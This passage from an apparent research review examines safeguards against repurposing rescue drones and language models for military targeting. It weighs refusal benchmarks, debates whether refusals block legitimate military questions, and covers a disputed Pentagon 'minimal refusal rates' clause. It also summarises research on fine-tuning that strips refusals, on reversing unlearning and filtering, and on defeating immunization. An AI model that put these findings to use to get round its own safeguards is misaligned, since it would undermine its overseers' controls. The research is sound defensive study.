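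The researchers did not measure how accurately the models found targets, whether the choices complied with the law of armed conflict, or how useful the models would be in a real weapon. They also did not ask the models to make strike decisions, which models typically refuse to do. Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated, and models may be more willing to mark targets in those than in real footage, although the Minab images were real. General-purpose models were also too slow and needed too much computing power to guide live attacks from on board a drone.

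Vals AI is more worried about a slower use, in which someone has a language model label large amounts of battlefield footage and then trains a dedicated targeting system on the labels. Labels made on someone else's server would ease the shortage of military training images and so make the search drone easier to repurpose, even if its supplier has protected it well.

### Knowing the rules of war

A supplier might hope that a model with a thorough knowledge of military law would refuse when it should. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge in 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions. The questions come from three US sources: the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers the conduct of service members. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the text of the rules, and people then checked them.

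One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is the rule of proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions. Average accuracy ranged from 81% for Mistral 7B to 95% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models did better at identifying facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing considerations.

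A high score on the benchmark shows that a model can pick the correct rule from three options. It doesn't measure whether the model would help choose a target, and a model that knows the rule of proportionality would be more useful to a strike cell than one that doesn't. The benchmark also counts every refusal as a failure because it treats all 519 questions as legitimate. A supplier who tuned a model to score well would therefore be training it not to refuse, at least for questions about lawful operations.

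Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest rate, at 1.7%, or nine questions. Johns and colleagues had removed violent content from the questions by hand, and they counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a few of these may have been formatting mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen refused questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because borders and sovereignty are politically sensitive. These questions were about how to obey the law, but the models seem to have reacted to their vocabulary. Vocabulary is a poor guide to purpose, and a user who wants help with a strike can easily avoid such words.

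### When the possessor has the weights

Vals AI could change only what it sent to the models, but someone who has the weights can change the model itself. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals survive such changes in 21 open-weight language models with up to about 8 billion parameters (individual weights). It tested nine kinds of tampering, including two that fine-tuned the models on harmless material to represent a user who weakens the refusals by accident.

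After each attempt, they gave the model harmful requests and scored its replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. A convincing reply can still be wrong, so they also gave the model a general test of knowledge and reasoning. An attempt counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score on that test. Without this limit, one model, Qwen3-8B, became very compliant, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, leaving it of little use.

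Even with the condition in place, the worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74, including the five with published defences against tampering. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The worst case is the right figure for judging a mission limit, because whoever has the model chooses the tampering method.

Some of the models refused only weakly even before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 at that stage, which accounts for much of its final 0.90. Larger models do not seem to resist tampering better, though the evidence is thin. In a smaller set of trials, one kind of tampering brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

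An honest customer, such as a rescue service, might reasonably fine-tune a model on its own radio procedures and maps. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmless fine-tuning led to an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious kinds. Hossain and colleagues chose the training settings that did the most damage, so 0.35 is closer to a bad result than a typical one. Still, a supplier who tests the refusals before delivery cannot assume they will be as strong after the customer adapts the model.

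None of the requests was specifically about targeting, and the score measures how badly refusals failed, not the cost of the tampering. Still, the result gives little reason for optimism under the formula for repurposing cost. Training an open-weight model to refuse adds the cost of tampering to one route for repurposing it, and researchers successfully tampered with every model they tried while preserving most of its ability.

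### The military's case against refusals

Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about violence. They need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and may need answers quickly. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner AI, a developer of military language models, set out to measure how often models fail to answer such questions. US Army veterans, chief among them a man with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without help from AI. The queries had to be realistic, common in military work and likely to provoke a refusal.

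The team tested the queries on 31 public models and three military ones. A second model sorted the replies that looked evasive into outright refusals, deflections (a vague answer or a change of subject) and admissions that the tested model didn't know. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most queries, 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, 1.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% outright. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% and returned a blank reply to another 12.8%, probably because a separate safeguard on the service had activated.

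The veterans deliberately picked queries that models tend to refuse, so these rates do not mean that soldiers would get nothing from GPT-5 Nano on an ordinary day. FitzGerald and colleagues measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. They have a commercial interest in concluding that public models are unsuitable, and they released only one of their three question sets, a synthetic one they describe as unrealistic. But the selection of queries does not explain the wide gap between models, since every model received the same ones. Two suppliers with similar aims can evidently differ greatly in what their models refuse.

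EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter model answered only 3.0% of the queries. The company had built it by training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on military material, and the original model also answered 3.0%. Evidently harmless fine-tuning, which has been found to wear refusals down, does not always do so, and a supplier could not predict the effect from the subject of the new training data alone. FitzGerald and colleagues also removed most of the refusals from this model, which somewhat worsened its performance on other military tasks.

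Johns and colleagues, whose work the US Office of Naval Research partly funded, conclude that suppliers should not train military models to refuse requests when refusing would interfere with a mission. They would keep unrelated safety behaviour, such as not revealing personal information. They add that a refusal leaves the operator to proceed without help. In their benchmark, for example, a soldier could ask how to treat a detainee and get no answer, which would not protect anyone.

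The argument is strong for a general military assistant. It is weaker for a system that a coastguard has bought for rescue, because its users don't need it to rank artillery targets. But before walking towards a casualty, a rescue crew might still ask how a landmine goes off, and a model that reacts to vocabulary could well refuse to answer. A supplier who wants to limit the mission this way has to either accept some refusals like that or loosen the training and let more targeting requests through.

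### "Minimal refusal rates"

A Pentagon document suggests that the largest military customer would prefer models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept obtained the document, a version of an agreement with OpenAI, through a lawsuit under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agreement expanded a 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million. Among other things, it requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

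OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The denials are open to doubt. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. A separate paper, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. Neither side has produced the full contract. The update that OpenAI signed on 27 February still has the section on mission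 models, but the government has blacked out its text. The Intercept also has an interest in the dispute, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI says it refused the clause, which is quite possible. But by its own account, the department proposed the wording. The customer would then have asked the supplier to remove a mission limit, the refusal training, before delivery. A customer that also held the weights would not need to ask the supplier to remove it.

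## Removing capabilities by filtering data and by unlearning

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a supplier might do better to deliver a model that lacks knowledge useful for lethal missions. *Data filtering* leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove something a model has already learned.

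A model that never learned a subject and a model that suppresses it can get the same low score before delivery, but in theory the first takes more work to retrain once someone else has the weights. That person has to teach it the subject, which takes data and computing time, while a little fine-tuning may be enough to restore the suppressed knowledge in the second. Most of the evidence supports this theory, which is the rationale for filtering, but researchers challenged it in October 2026.

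### How a filter works

A supplier first decides which subjects to keep out of the model and builds a filter to detect documents about them. It uses the filter to remove those documents from the training data, then trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The supplier then has to test that the model lacks the unwanted knowledge and that its other capabilities have not suffered. Mistakes are expensive because the supplier may discover that the filter was bad only at the end of a long training run.

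O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to produce language models without "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless themselves but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. Their filter had two stages. The first searched for words from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these words to be flagged and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to discard.

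The filtering took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including one on unfiltered data for comparison. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, more than 8% of the total. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

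Much of what a filter catches is harmless. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the unwanted documents, but then only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. A detector that searches for people has the same trade-off between missed people and false alarms. A language model trained on hundreds of millions of documents can do without some harmless biology documents, but a rescue detector trained on a few thousand aerial pictures might not be able to do without every picture that has an army lorry in it.

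### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps (weight updates) on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. The filtered models resisted this training, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of an unwanted subject.

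Each of these attempts took about 17 hours on two chips, which even a small company could manage. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone who can run 100 could easily run more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the documents and test questions they used had reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, filtering makes a model more expensive to repurpose mainly because of the price of data, and it adds the least expense for a possessor who already has that data. An army that has flown drones over a war for several years has a large archive of pictures of the vehicles that a supplier would leave out of the training data.

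A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models with public weights, but also warns that filtered models can use knowledge supplied to them.

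Developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The training data for Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for the open version of ESM3 leaves out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. It is unclear how much the filtering slowed them, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

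### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that filtering data guarantees tamper resistance. It measures what a model retains by the mutual information between its weights and the excluded data, which is roughly how much someone could find out about that data by studying the weights. Perfect filtering brings this to zero, but the paper argues that even zero does not establish how fast the model will learn the subject later.

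Different sets of weights can produce the same answers, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, and a step of the same size can affect each set differently. Adding 1 to the second number, for example, raises the first product to 30 and the second to 36. Two models can therefore behave identically and contain the same information, yet learn at different speeds. If the possessor can easily switch from one set of weights to another, any guarantee has to hold for the set that learns fastest.

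Rosati and colleagues also construct a very simple model that was never trained on the excluded data and reveals nothing about it, yet learns the task in a single training step. It can do so because its input already contains everything the task needs and only a connection is missing. Nobody would deploy such a model, but a detector that recognises cars, lorries and tractors very well and was never trained on tanks is in a somewhat similar position.

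They tested the argument on O'Brien and colleagues' models by fine-tuning them on biology questions for 293 steps. They also rewrote each model's weights in a form that left its initial answers unchanged but was chosen to make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. The table shows average accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
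|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the questions used in fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model scored 69.3%, about the same as the original unfiltered model's 68.9%. The rewritten unfiltered model, whose training data included all the biology, scored lower on new questions than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights represent the model.

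This goes further than their evidence. The figures are averages of three runs, with 100 new questions and a small fraction of the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. They come from the full set of biology questions, which O'Brien and colleagues had found easy to game because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so some of the improvement may be skill at taking the test. More seriously, Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. By their own principle, each model should be judged at its fastest, and filtering's advantage might return if the unfiltered model also speeds up.

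The theoretical point still holds despite these objections. A supplier who proves that certain data never entered the training has not proved that the model will be slow to learn it. Rosati and colleagues describe this as a limit on guarantees and accept that filtering may still be useful. O'Brien's team does not seem to have published a reply. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported in November that when a subject was actively suppressed during training, relearning it took more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. But this is also a measured learning speed, so it is open to the same question.

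### Unlearning

Filtering is available only to a supplier who trains the model from scratch. Many suppliers start from a model that somebody else has trained, and for them unlearning is the affordable option. A simple version, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call gradient difference, adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

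*J*(*θ*) = −*F*(*θ*) + *α* × *K*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for all the model's weights. Loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. *F*(*θ*) is the loss on the material to forget, and *K*(*θ*) is the loss on the material to keep. The minus sign makes training favor a higher *F*(*θ*), and *α* sets how heavily training penalizes a higher *K*(*θ*).

In an invented example, *α* is 3, *F* starts at 2 and *K* starts at 1, so *J* = −2 + 3 × 1 = 1. A change to the weights that raises *F* to 4 and *K* to 1.1 lowers *J* to −0.7, so training moves the weights in that direction. A change that raises *F* to 4 but doubles *K* increases *J* to 2, so training avoids it.

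The unlearning formula rewards bad predictions about the unwanted subject. It doesn't measure whether the information has been removed from the weights, so a model can score well by learning to answer badly while retaining the information.

Deeb and Roger devised a way to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They took facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made the language model Llama 3 8B unlearn them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had removed the facts, relearning some would not help the model recall the rest. Yet with every unlearning method they tried, accuracy on the 157 facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right, so 88%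 somewhat overstates the share of knowledge recovered, but most of the knowledge had evidently only been hidden.

In one partial exception, the model had learned invented birthdays through recent fine-tuning, and two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above guessing. Late additions may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, but this is not much use to a supplier, who could instead go back to the copy of the model saved before the addition.

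Shilov and colleagues later compared unlearning with filtering by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. To catch up with an ordinary model, it needed to train on 13 million tokens of biology after unlearning with RMU, a widely used method, and 85 million after filtering. A stricter filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science raised the filtering figure only to 92 million.

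They also tried confining biology knowledge to a reserved part of the network during training and deleting that part at the end. Relearning again took 92 million tokens. This method worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the advantage of filtering depends on how it is done. They removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, relearning medicine after whole documents were filtered out took only 1.5 times as much text as relearning it after RMU. Hiding individual medical words and phrases, while keeping the rest of each document, raised this to 13 times as much. It also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. Both papers appeared before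 Rosati and colleagues' objection and measured learning speed on the weights as training left them.

### Forgotten classes in image models

Unlearning appears to work well in object detectors when only the finished product is tested. *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) describes a detector that forgot five classes, including "person". Its score on those classes fell from 44.5 out of 100 to below 1, while its score on the others stayed at about 55. Suppliers can evidently make a detector stop reporting people, but it would then be useless to rescue services, which need to find them.

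The order of training mattered. In another trial, the detector first forgot the five classes, which lowered their score to 3.4, and then learned new kinds of animal. The score for the forgotten classes rose to 7.7 after it learned birds and 11.1 after it learned dogs. A customer who updates a detector for an innocent purpose could therefore weaken the mission limit without knowing it.

A model can also forget a class of object and still detect those objects. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) shows output from a model that outlines objects in pictures and was never trained on dogs. The model sometimes outlined a dog correctly but labelled it a cat or a cow. A detector that has never learned "tank" might likewise mark a tank as a lorry, and the operator would still get its position.

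*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) introduced a method that effectively restores an image class a model has unlearned, using only a few pictures of that class. The paper reports that existing fine-tuning attacks did not work well for this purpose.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, restored forgotten classes without using any pictures. They tested ten unlearning methods and found that after several of them, the network still grouped images of the forgotten class together internally. Unlearning had mainly changed the last step, which attaches a name to the group. For comparison, they included models retrained from scratch without the class. The table shows some of their results for small pictures in 100 categories. Each figure is the average share of images from the missing class that the model recognised.

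| How the class was removed | Before recovery | Recovery with five pictures | Recovery with no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the training data | 0% | 40% | 47% |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 0% | 88% | 97% |
| Unlearned with DELETE | 0% | 55% | 61% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 0% | 41% | 36% |

Bad Teacher did little more than hide the class. The top row is more troubling for a supplier who relies on filtering, because those models were never trained on the class. They could still identify nearly half of its images using what they had learned about the other 99 classes. Recovery without pictures lowered their accuracy on those other classes by about 8 percentage points. In a similar test with only ten classes, the never-trained models reached just 33% on the missing class, perhaps because fewer of the other classes resembled it.

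Some newer unlearning methods may hold up better. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a test of one on a model that answers questions about pictures. After the model was retrained on 20% of the forgotten data, its accuracy on the forgotten material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. However, the method's developers ran this test themselves, and earlier methods also looked secure until someone designed an attack for them.

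### What could come out of a rescue model

Suppliers have had the most success removing large, distinct fields of knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering out an entire area of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic or a tendency such as rudeness does not. It describes closely entangled abilities, such as attacking and defending computer networks, as an open problem.

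Medicine and biology are closely related, but Rathi and Radford separated them fairly well by filtering training data. The resulting models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, while losing a little knowledge of biology and no measurable knowledge of other sciences. Targeting is harder to classify because it involves both specialist knowledge found in particular documents and ordinary visual recognition.

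Information about weapon effects is the best candidate for removal. A language model can plan searches without data on which munitions destroy which kinds of building, how far the fragments fly, or how staff estimate collateral damage. A filter could find much of this material because it has its own vocabulary and tends to appear in specialised texts. The filter would need careful limits, because rescuers in a war zone need information about blast injuries and unexploded shells. The supplier could also train the filtered model to refuse questions about weapons. In Rathi and Radford's tests, models trained with medical words hidden learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as unfiltered models.

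The protection would be modest, however. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with abstracts suggests that a user could paste in a page from a weapons manual and get a competent answer. The user could also ask a different model. A strike cell already employs people who know what its weapons do, so losing the model's help would only be an inconvenience.

The names and distinguishing features of military vehicles are a second candidate for removal, since a coastguard does not need them. If the training data left out pictures of these vehicles, the possessor would have to collect and label their own. But the detector would keep what it had learned about vehicles in general, and Dehghani and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge is a good basis for learning a new type.

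Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this filter. A researcher could train one rescue detector on data that includes military vehicles and another on data without them, then count how many labelled pictures the second needs to catch up with the first. To meet Rosati and colleagues' objection, the researcher would also have to let both detectors learn as fast as possible. This would measure how much work the filter adds to repurposing a detector, at least for attacks that depend on the type of vehicle.

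A search-and-rescue drone must be able to find both people and vehicles, because a missing hiker may be in a car and a shipwrecked crew in a boat. A supplier could try to leave people in uniform out of the training data, but the drone might then overlook the downed pilot it was sent to find. Tracking an object and calculating its position depend largely on geometry and ordinary software, so there is little training data to filter. The drone has not learned to distinguish fighters from civilians, so there is no such ability to remove. Someone with a filtered drone would not need to retrain it for a strike that requires only the current position of a lorry or a group of people.

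## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

A supplier can use filtering or unlearning to try to keep an ability out of a model, and *immunization* to try to stop anyone from adding it later. To immunize a model, the supplier changes it before release so that fine-tuning it for a chosen harmful task works poorly. An immunized search drone would still find swimmers, and the coastguard could still retrain it for a new camera, but anyone who tried to teach it to recognise tanks would make little progress.

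### Rehearsing the attack

Most immunization methods rehearse the attack before it happens. The supplier repeats a cycle like this one, often hundreds of times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for the forbidden task, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now does the forbidden task.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the next copy will do worse.
4. Train the model a little more on its permitted task to repair any damage.

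To train a model to resist later fine-tuning, the supplier needs examples of the forbidden task. To keep a rescue drone from learning to recognise tanks, its maker would have to collect and label pictures of tanks, and would then have to protect that targeting data set.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the scheme to image models. They took the name from a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technology on Earth in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. They set three goals. The model should still do its original task about as well as before (intactness). It should do badly at the restricted task as delivered (non-transferability), and it should still do badly after someone has fine-tuned it for that task (non-fine-tunability). In slightly simplified notation, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

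*J*(*θ*) = −E[*L*(*φ*(*f*), *x*)] + *μ* × E[*L*(*f*, *z*)]

Here *f* is the model, *θ* is again its weights, and *L* is the loss. *φ* is a way of fine-tuning, so *φ*(*f*) is the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it. *x* is a picture from the restricted task and *z* is a picture from the original task. E is an average, which in the first term is over many pictures and many ways of fine-tuning. The minus sign rewards a high loss for the attacker, and *μ* sets how much the original task counts.

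The unlearning formula has the same form but lacks *φ*. Unlearning penalises a model's current ability at the unwanted task, whereas this formula penalises its ability after further training.

No formula gives the result of fine-tuning in advance, so Deng and colleagues simulate up to 50 rounds of it at a time and add up the attacker's errors along the way. They also had to replace the usual loss for the restricted task, because its adjustments get larger as the model gets worse and training soon becomes unstable. One replacement makes the model bad at every way of classifying the restricted pictures. Another does this only for a chosen classification, so a model could become bad at guessing race from a face but still do other tasks with faces. A rescue drone would need the second kind, because the coastguard also has to find vehicles.

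### How well it worked on image models

Deng and colleagues judge protection by comparing fine-tuning the protected model with training a blank model from scratch. Protection can at most make fine-tuning as hard as training from scratch, because an attacker who found it harder would use a blank model instead. If fine-tuning the protected model works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original, unprotected model, they count it as a partial success for the attacker.

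In the main experiment, the original task was to sort pictures into ten easy categories, and the restricted task was to sort different pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The table shows accuracy on the restricted task after 20 passes through the training pictures, or 5,000 steps.

| Starting point | Accuracy on the restricted task |
|---|---|
| Blank model | 62.7% |
| Original model, unprotected | 84.8% |
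| Model with an older protection that ignores fine-tuning | 84.4% |
| Model protected by the new method | 15.2% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. The method also worked on other network designs, where the worst result for the defender was 18.0%. In an image generator meant to stay bad at generating faces, the error after 20 passes was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

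These results are striking, but the experiment gave the defender an advantage. Deng and colleagues split the training pictures for each restricted task in half and gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker, so the attacker's pictures looked just like the ones in the rehearsal. An army that captures a drone will have its own pictures, taken with its own cameras over its own terrain.

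### TAR and language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The supplier first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then trains the model against simulated attacks on that safeguard. As in the image method, one part of the training objective is meant to make the attacks fail, and the other to preserve the model's general ability.

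Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks by rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the model spreads probability across many possible next words. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. It worked better than the more obvious method of rewarding a high loss, which made the attacker's loss jump for the first few steps and then drop again, so the attacker only had to keep training.

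TAR's developers tested the method on Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The attacks rehearsed during training lasted 64 steps, while most of the 28 test attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. After the test attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 31.3% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A model protected with RMU, the unlearning method from the filtering comparisons, had recovered to 57.7%.

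In the chemistry experiment, TAR lowered the model's score on general questions from 68.2% to 57.9%, which Tamirisa and colleagues call a modest trade-off. A rescue service would probably not consider losing a similar share of its detections modest. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Two of the 28 attacks, which used a cheap and common kind of fine-tuning, defeated the protection.

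*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later found the method weaker than this. It retested ten published defences, including TAR, by fine-tuning a model protected by each at five speeds until it answered 60% of the biology questions. At the slowest speed, the TAR model stayed below that level for the full 510 steps. At the other four, it reached 60% after 66 to 126 steps on average, compared with 10 to 30 for an unprotected model. TAR made the attack three to seven times as long at those speeds, but an attack on an unprotected model is very short. None of the ten defences worked at every speed, though a model trained on filtered data lasted longest at the fastest speed.

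### Why some tasks are slow to learn

Another approach to immunization starts from the mathematics of training. Fine-tuning resembles walking downhill in the dark, with the loss as the height of the ground. In a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, long strides carry the walker up the opposite side, so the walker has to take short ones and moves slowly along the floor. The *condition number*, *k*, is the sharpest curvature of the ground divided by the gentlest. A perfectly round bowl has *k* = 1, and a long, narrow valley has a larger *k*.

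A supplier could therefore try to reshape the model so that *k* is large for the forbidden task and small for the permitted one. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple quadratic problem, where the ground is an exact bowl or valley. With the best fixed stride, each step multiplies the remaining error by at most

(*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1).

In the worst case, the number of steps needed to cut the error a hundredfold is

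*n* = ln 100 / ln((*k* + 1) / (*k* − 1)) ≈ 2.3 × *k*.

If each step takes a tenth of a second, the attacker has to wait this long:

| Condition number | Error left after each step | Steps for a hundredfold cut | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | about 23 | 2.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | about 2,300 | under 4 minutes |
| 375,000 | 99.9995% | about 864,000 | 1 day |

Raising the condition number from 10 to 1,000 makes learning a hundred times slower, but the attacker still finishes in about four minutes. To delay the same attacker by a day, the supplier would need a condition number of about 375,000.

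Zheng, Bai and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025). The guarantee they quote is looser than the one above and would allow about four times as many steps, so the attacker at *k* = 1,000 might need 15 minutes. They tested the method on two networks that classify everyday pictures. One forbidden task was recognising car models, and another used a set of photographs labelled by country.

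For car models, the method multiplied the condition number by 2.4 in a small network, ResNet18, and by 7.9 in a larger one, a vision transformer. If training time grows in proportion, as in the example, the attacker needs about two and a half times as long with the small network and eight times as long with the larger one. The largest increase was 21-fold, for countries in the larger network. After immunization against car models, the smaller network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the larger network's rose slightly. Zheng and colleagues also confirmed that both networks learned the car models more slowly after immunization. But they retrained only the last layer, and someone who has the weights can change every layer. Their theory also covers only simple linear models.

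In the theory's linear case, a supplier cannot make one task hard to learn and keep another easy if the main directions of variation in the two sets of data line up perfectly. Rescue and targeting drones film similar ground from similar heights with similar cameras, so their images probably vary in much the same ways. This pair of tasks therefore looks like a poor candidate for this method.

### Flat ground and a proof

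In November, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a large condition number does not guarantee slow learning. Training may start where the loss on the harmful task is steep and make most of its progress in a few steps. The researchers therefore also flattened the loss around the starting point, so that the first steps of harmful training achieve little.

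They tested the two changes separately and together, in a setting where the supplier runs the fine-tuning and a customer slips harmful examples into the data. Without protection, 23.9% of the model's replies to malicious requests were harmful. A larger condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flatter ground alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%, which suggests that the condition number mattered less than the flatter ground.

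The results differed when the attacker had the weights and used only harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful replies after increasing amounts of training.

| Passes through the harmful examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 43% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method | 1% | 3% | 27% | 50% | 53% |

The new method is far better at first, but most of its advantage is gone by 50 passes. Nguyen and colleagues say that it slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They also warn that it may protect less well against harmful behaviour that differs from the examples they immunized the model against.

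Rosati and colleagues built a stronger defence, but also proved that an expert can get around it. Their method makes the model's error so sensitive to small changes in its weights that ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model before it learns anything. The method took seconds to apply and left the model's normal answers almost unchanged. At high enough strength, it defeated all the standard training methods they tried, including some designed to cope with this sensitivity. However, someone who understands what the supplier did can restore fast learning by making the model larger, and the extra size grows only in proportion to how thoroughly they undo the change.

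The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. Most common network designs roughly satisfy its assumptions about how the network is built. Rosati and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will have to come from something other than slowing training, but they don't say what.

### When the attacker departs from the rehearsal

A supplier can rehearse only the attacks it thinks of. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested four immunization methods against attacks other than the rehearsed ones. The methods were Zheng and colleagues' and three others, IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP. Some tests used an image generator that was supposed to stay unable to imitate particular artists, from Van Gogh to living illustrators. Others used networks that sort pictures, and the four forbidden tasks were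 sorting two sets of 196 car models, one set of dishes and one of flowers.

They measured protection as the percentage by which immunization lowers the attacker's success. If an ordinary model scores 50 on the forbidden task after fine-tuning and the immunized one scores 40, the protection is 20%. A negative figure means the immunized model learned the task better than the ordinary one.

Li and colleagues changed one thing about the attacker at a time: the data, the way of fine-tuning, or the starting form of the weights. These are the averages over five artists for two of the methods.

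| What the attacker did differently | Protection left, IMMA | Protection left, CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the attack was as rehearsed | 20% | 30% |
| Used other pictures by the same artist | 13% | 21% |
| Made several changes to the data together | 6% | 16% |
| Changed the way of fine-tuning | 3% | 9% |
| Rewrote the weights without changing the model's output | 8% | 10% |

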